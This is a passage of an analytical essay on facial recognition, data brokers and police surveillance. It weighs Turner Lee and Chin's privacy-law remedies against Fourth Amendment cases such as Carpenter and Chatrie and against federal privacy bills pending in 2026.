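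In November 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith let Osorio's lawsuit proceed and ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports. He also refused, at this stage, to give Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated clearly established law. The ruling could change how officers act because it exposes a detective to personal liability for conduct that departmental policy had failed to prevent. But Kilmer denies wrongdoing, no court has decided the facts, and a trial judge's opinion does not bind other courts.

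Meredith saw "good reason" to think that no warrant would have been issued if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio. NACDL's brief in *Ohio v. Tolbert* describes a similar omission. A detective told a judge that police had "received an identification" from a police intelligence center, without saying that it came from a face search that returned photos of several people. A judge who does not know about the search cannot ask what other evidence police have. New Jersey lawmakers are considering a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

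Turner Lee and Chin recommend training for state and local officers. Training could improve their judgment, especially if it taught them how often the top candidate is wrong. It would do less to stop an officer who knows the rule and ignores it, as Osorio alleges Kilmer did.

Turner Lee went further in her 2024 testimony, proposing that prosecutors be required to disclose face searches to defendants, who could then challenge the software's reliability. She also proposed letting public defenders run their own searches for evidence of innocence. Disclosure would have helped Willie Allen Lynch, who never got to see the four other matches. It would do less for someone like Robert Williams, who was arrested and held for 30 hours before any trial.

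She also suggested that lawmakers might prohibit face searches in investigations of minor or nonviolent offenses. This might be her most effective proposal against wrongful arrests, because it could have prevented the searches that led police to Oliver and Williams, and perhaps those for Reid, Lipps and Osorio. But some thefts and frauds would go unsolved. The ban would also reduce the difference in the number of people identified from each group, but not the ratio. If police ran half as many searches in the thought experiment, they would identify about 30 people from one group and 10 from the other, which is still three to one.

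Turner Lee proposed a compensation fund for people already harmed, to be developed by the Civil Rights Commission with the Department of Justice. She also argued that neither companies nor the federal government should be shielded from claims. A fund could repay Parks's legal fees, but it is less clear what it could do about Richardson's loss of custody. None of her proposals would remove mugshots from police databases, such as those of people who were never convicted, although that would address the skew directly.

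## Privacy law as a protection for civil rights

Turner Lee and Chin's main remedy would also leave old mugshots in police files, because the privacy law they propose applies only to companies. They still expect it to help, because police depend on private data and software that current law barely limits (premise 4) and Congress can regulate companies far more easily than local police (premise 5).

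### How private data reaches police

Clearview AI's database of web photos includes people whom police have never arrested, and a search returns matching images and their sources. By 2021, more than 3,100 federal and local agencies had worked with the company, according to the Brookings paper.

Vigilant Solutions collects photos of license plates, with locations, from billions of cars parked outside homes, stores and offices. About 3,000 local agencies had bought access by 2016. Together, months of sightings of a car can show where its driver sleeps, works and prays. Amazon's Ring, which makes doorbell cameras, had arrangements with almost 2,000 local agencies that let officers ask owners for recordings without a warrant. Owners could refuse these requests, but neighbors who appeared in the recordings could not.

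Location data reaches government agencies less directly, through data brokers, as Resch (2026) describes in Criminal Legal News. A broker may pay the developer of a weather or coupon app to include code that collects the phone's location. Brokers can also get location data from the automatic auctions that decide which ad a phone displays. The request for bids may include the phone's coordinates and advertising ID, and companies that lose the auction can still keep them. Brokers combine these records and sell them, and their buyers have included Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection.

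Local police can also afford to buy location data. In *Surveillance for Sale*, her 2023 report, Chin writes that Fog Data Science sold police location histories from more than 250 million US devices for under $10,000 a year. The data don't include names, but a phone that spends every night at one address is easy to link to a person. Chin also cites a January 2022 report, declassified in 2023, in which the government acknowledged that the office overseeing all 18 intelligence organizations lacked complete information about their contracts with data brokers.

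Some of Chin's examples directly concern race or religion. Brokers reportedly sold data from Muslim prayer apps to defense contractors, and the company Mobilewalla tracked about 17,000 devices at Black Lives Matter demonstrations in 2020. She does not report that police bought the Mobilewalla data. Like the historical cases behind premise 1, these examples show what the tools make possible, but not who bears most of the burden.

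Premise 4 is therefore strong for location data and for face searches that go beyond government files. It is weaker for mugshot searches, where a company may supply only the software. The customer counts are also old, and they show only how many agencies had access. Those agencies could have run thousands of searches a year or almost none.

### What the Fourth Amendment leaves open

The Fourth Amendment generally requires a warrant when the government intrudes on a reasonable expectation of privacy. In two cases from the 1970s, the Supreme Court held that people have no such expectation in their bank records or the phone numbers they dial, because they have given that information to a company. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine.

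The Supreme Court declined to extend the third-party doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Prosecutors had made phone companies hand over 127 days of Timothy Carpenter's location records without showing probable cause. The Court ruled that the government generally needs a warrant to obtain such records, but it called the decision narrow and did not discuss government purchases of data, which were not at issue.

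Government lawyers took advantage of that silence. According to Chin, the Defense Intelligence Agency wrote in 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* to require a warrant for buying commercially available data. The legal experts she cites disagree. Four at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, argued that the ruling's broad language covers other sensitive data, while Orin Kerr of Berkeley's law school argued that the government needs no justification to buy data from a willing seller.

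The willing seller in Kerr's argument is not the person whose location records are sold. Jake Laperruque, also of the Center, compares the practice to police paying a landlord $100 for a spare key to search a tenant's home. The comparison works only if people have a claim to their location records similar to a tenant's claim to a home.

The Supreme Court moved the law in that direction in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police investigating a credit union robbery in Virginia had used a geofence warrant, which required Google to produce data on every phone within 150 meters of the credit union around the time of the crime. The government argued that obtaining a short stretch of data was not a search and that Okello Chatrie had given up his privacy by sharing his location with Google. The Court rejected both arguments and held that users reasonably regard such records as their own, even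 when Google stores them.

*Chatrie* concerned data that police had compelled a company to produce. Resch found no court that had directly decided whether buying similar data from a broker is a search. In *When Can the Government Get Your Data?*, the privacy scholar Daniel Solove (2026) answers "Maybe" to the question of whether the government can still buy such data. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, argue that paying for the data should make no difference. But they expect a court challenge to take years, partly because agencies keep their purchases secret.

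The *Chatrie* ruling probably helps least with faces. Laperruque and Ringrose read it as basing protection on how sensitive the data are and whether the person shared them so that others could see or use them. People who post a picture publicly usually want others to see it, though they may not want it used in a police search. Solove thinks the ruling recognizes some privacy even in public places, which might eventually limit face searches of a crowd. For now, the case for constitutional protection is weaker for Clearview's photos than for a phone's location.

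Federal statutes also leave a gap. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 stops phone companies from voluntarily giving customer records to the government. But as Chin explains, it does not stop them from selling some of those records to a broker, which can then sell them to the government. In 2018 Senator Ron Wyden drew attention to location data from the four largest carriers that had reached police in roughly this way.

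### How much power does Congress have over local police?

Turner Lee and Chin are right that Congress does not run local police departments, but their argument understates what Congress can do. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 already specifies when state and local officers need a warrant or subpoena to get records from a phone company. Congress could extend that law to data brokers without passing a comprehensive privacy law.

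Congress can also attach conditions to federal grants. Turner Lee and Chin write that a 2021 bill for a moratorium on federal use of facial recognition would not affect state and local police. But the bill would have withheld some federal grants from states and cities without their own moratoriums.

A comprehensive law still has one advantage over a ban on purchases, because police also get data without buying it. In the first half of 2020, American law enforcement agencies sent Apple, Google, Facebook and Microsoft more than 112,000 legal requests for data, and the companies complied with about 85 percent. A ban on purchases would not affect those requests, but a law that stopped companies from keeping the data would leave them with nothing to hand over.

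### The four duties on companies

The first duty is to let people see and delete the data a company holds about them. When the Brookings paper appeared, Clearview offered this only to Californians. Illinois residents could opt out of search results, and everyone else could only ask Clearview to remove links to pages that other sites had already taken down. A national right would let anyone delete their data from the database, so police could no longer find them there.

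But few people are likely to use it, because they would first have to know that Clearview has their photo. In *Bridging the Gaps* (2020), an earlier proposal with Cameron Kerry and John Morris, Turner Lee and Chin argued that a federal law should shift the burden of data protection from individuals to businesses. They also wanted to exempt small and medium-sized companies from access and deletion requests. Congress would have to define that exemption carefully, since a startup with few employees can hold billions of photos.

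Data minimization protects people without requiring them to do anything. A weather app needs a phone's location to show the forecast, but it does not need to sell the location to a broker, so the rule would cut off much of the brokers' supply. Limiting the data a company holds can also limit what police can obtain. Google, which received most of the known geofence requests, now keeps location histories on users' own phones, though no privacy law required the change. Laperruque and Ringrose note that Google therefore has nothing to give officers who bring a new geofence warrant.

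How much a privacy law would restrict Clearview depends heavily on its wording. The 2022 paper's proposal would limit companies to what their "original business purpose" requires, but Clearview could reply that its purpose has always been to identify faces. The 2020 proposal is stricter because it would limit companies to purposes that are reasonably foreseeable from their relationship with the individual, and Clearview has no relationship with most of the people in its photos. Either version could fail to restrict Clearview if the law exempted publicly available information, as many state privacy laws do.

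Turner Lee and Chin proposed adding rules for biometric data. Bills at the time ranged from a ban on facial recognition by data aggregators to a requirement that companies get consent before processing biometric information. They wanted something in between, with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, studying the harms before writing the rules. Even the consent requirement would be difficult for Clearview to meet, because it would need permission from everyone in billions of photos.

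Illinois is a real test because its biometric privacy law requires consent and applies only to private companies. In May 2022, a month after the Brookings paper, Clearview settled an American Civil Liberties Union lawsuit brought under that law. It agreed to stop selling its database to most private businesses nationwide and to deny Illinois state and local police access to it for five years. The settlement is the best evidence for the step from premise 5 to the conclusion, because police lost access to a face search tool through a law that does not regulate them.

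The last duty is to audit algorithms for disparate impact. Audits could push vendors to fix or withdraw software with unequal error rates, but they would not reduce the data available to police. They would also do little about unequal policing, because a vendor can measure how often its software confuses two Black women but may not know whom detectives search for or arrest. Turner Lee and Chin recognize this limit and say that police must examine the products too.

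### The civil-rights clause in *Bridging the Gaps*

The 2020 proposal addresses discrimination more directly. It tries to reconcile two Senate bills, one by Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and the other by Roger Wicker, a Republican. Kerry and colleagues would give every company a duty of care not to cause foreseeable injuries, including violations of anti-discrimination law. Large data holders would also have to assess algorithms with significant effects on people before using them, and audit the results afterward.

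The civil-rights clause shifts the burden of proof to the company once an algorithm is shown to treat a protected group differently. The company must then justify the difference and show that no less discriminatory method would work. This matters because people outside a company rarely know how its software works or what alternatives it considered.

Suppose tests show that a vendor's search software produces ten times as many false positives for Black women as for Black men. The vendor might answer that its product is accurate overall and helps solve crimes. But federal tests in 2019 found competing algorithms with no detectable difference of this kind, so the vendor would struggle to show that no less discriminatory product was available. A constitutional claim would require proof of discriminatory intent, which would be nearly impossible to get here.

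Kerry and colleagues would let individuals sue, but most would first have to give the company a chance to fix the problem, and they would usually recover only their actual losses. Someone like Nijeer Parks could calculate his legal costs. He would still have to show that the company caused the harm, even though a detective had agreed with the match and police had sought the warrant.

Anita Allen and Christopher Muhawe have written a paper on whether privacy is a civil right. The question matters in practice for this remedy because privacy law and civil rights law protect against different things. A right to delete photos is the same for everyone, and a company can honor it fully without making policing more equal. A civil-rights clause covers differences between groups, but it can allow extensive surveillance as long as everyone is surveilled equally.

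### Two cases that test the remedy

Turner Lee and Chin do not work through the hardest cases for their proposal, including the Parks case in their own paper. The search that led police to Parks matched him to his driver's license photo, which the state held. Duties to delete and minimize data would not have removed that photo, because they bind only companies such as Clearview. An audit might have covered the software if a private vendor had supplied it. But one bad match does not prove disparate impact, and more accurate software might still have matched Parks if he looked enough like the man on the fake license.

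The other possibility is that a privacy law works. In the same imaginary county, two groups each have 100 offenders, and police hold mugshots of 60 from the first group and 20 from the second. If Clearview has photos of 90 percent of the offenders missing from the mugshot files, police with both databases can identify 96 offenders from the first group and 92 from the second.

If the law then emptied Clearview's database, police would again identify 60 people in the first group and 20 in the second, a drop of 36 and 72. Both groups would gain privacy, but the group that police already watch less would gain twice as much. Police would go from identifying nearly equal numbers in the two groups to identifying three times as many people in the first.

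The law succeeds if its aim is to reduce surveillance of communities of color, and innocent people in the first group also face fewer false matches from web photos. But it makes the burden less equal. Turner Lee and Chin want both less surveillance and a more equal burden, so for face searches they would need a further measure, such as limits on which mugshots police may keep.

Location data do not raise the same problem, because police have no file of everyone's past movements. If brokers stopped selling the data, officers would usually have to get them from a phone company with a warrant. The remedy therefore suits location tracking better than it suits facial recognition, the paper's main subject.

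### Bans and the cost to policing

People who want a ban can argue from Turner Lee and Chin's own premises. In 2021, Minneapolis barred its government from buying facial recognition technology from outside companies, citing both higher error rates for communities of color and the heavier policing they already face. If even perfect software would reproduce unequal policing, an audit cannot solve the problem. A ban on police use would also cover searches of government photos, so an effective ban in New Jersey would have prevented the search that led to Parks.

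The counterargument is that these tools solve crimes. In *Chatrie*, officers had interviewed witnesses and watched surveillance footage but made no further progress until Google's data led them to a suspect. The later of the two city studies found less homicide after police adopted facial recognition. Purchased data also "clearly provides intelligence value", according to the intelligence report that Chin cites.

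This objection is stronger against data minimization than against a warrant requirement. Police with good evidence can still get records under a warrant requirement, but they can't get records that a company never kept, even to investigate a murder. Turner Lee and Chin propose some of both, and they do not estimate how many cases their proposal would leave unsolved. They also do not fully explain why their objections to accurate but unequal face searches call for guardrails instead of a ban.

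### Federal bills in late 2026

States have moved much faster than Congress. Three had comprehensive privacy laws when the Brookings paper appeared, and 22 did by June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026).

The main federal proposal this year is the SECURE Data Act, which Representative John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced in April. Zweifel-Keegan and Botero, in *SECURE Data Act*, call it the first major federal consumer privacy bill in years. A House subcommittee held a hearing on it in June. As written, the bill includes much of what Turner Lee and Chin asked for, including a right to delete data, opt-in consent for sensitive data and a minimization rule.

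The minimization rule is much weaker than theirs because companies could collect whatever is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for the purposes they disclose. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, told the subcommittee that businesses could keep doing what they want if they disclosed it in a privacy policy. A face search company could presumably collect faces under this rule if it disclosed that it uses them for searches.

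The bill would also override state laws on the same subjects. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the full committee, said it would invalidate state civil rights laws and stop Californians from deleting their data from all brokers in one step. Security Boulevard's *Hey Rocky, Watch Me Pull a Rabbit Out of My Hat* (2026) reports that California's privacy agency made a similar complaint about deletion and added that the bill omits risk assessments. If they are right, passing the bill could leave more data for police to buy in California than passing no federal privacy law. Kerry and colleagues had also accepted overriding some stronger state laws, but only those inconsistent with the federal one, and only for eight years.

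In 2022, a House committee approved a privacy bill that would have barred companies from using personal data in ways that discriminate by race. A late draft of its 2024 successor dropped that section, and neither bill became law. Fitzgerald (2026), in *America needs a strong privacy law. The SECURE Data Act isn’t it*, argues that any federal privacy law must limit harmful discrimination.

The narrower Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would restrict government purchases from data brokers. The House passed a version in April 2024, but it did not become law, and in July 2026 Laperruque and Ringrose were still urging Congress to pass it. Turner Lee and Chin pointed out a weakness in the 2021 version, which made much of its protection depend on whether a company had violated a website's terms or its own privacy policy.

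Supporters of such limits have also tried to attach them to the renewal of Section 702, which lets the government collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. Congress let that authority lapse in June without passing the reforms, though Resch writes that collection already approved can continue until about March 2027. Guariglia (2026) writes in *EFF to Congress* that in November, supporters of Section 702 were trying to renew it through a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defense bill. In *Don't hand Trump warrantless mass surveillance powers in year-end defense budget!*, Demand Progress wants lawmakers to reject the renewal unless it also stops agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get.
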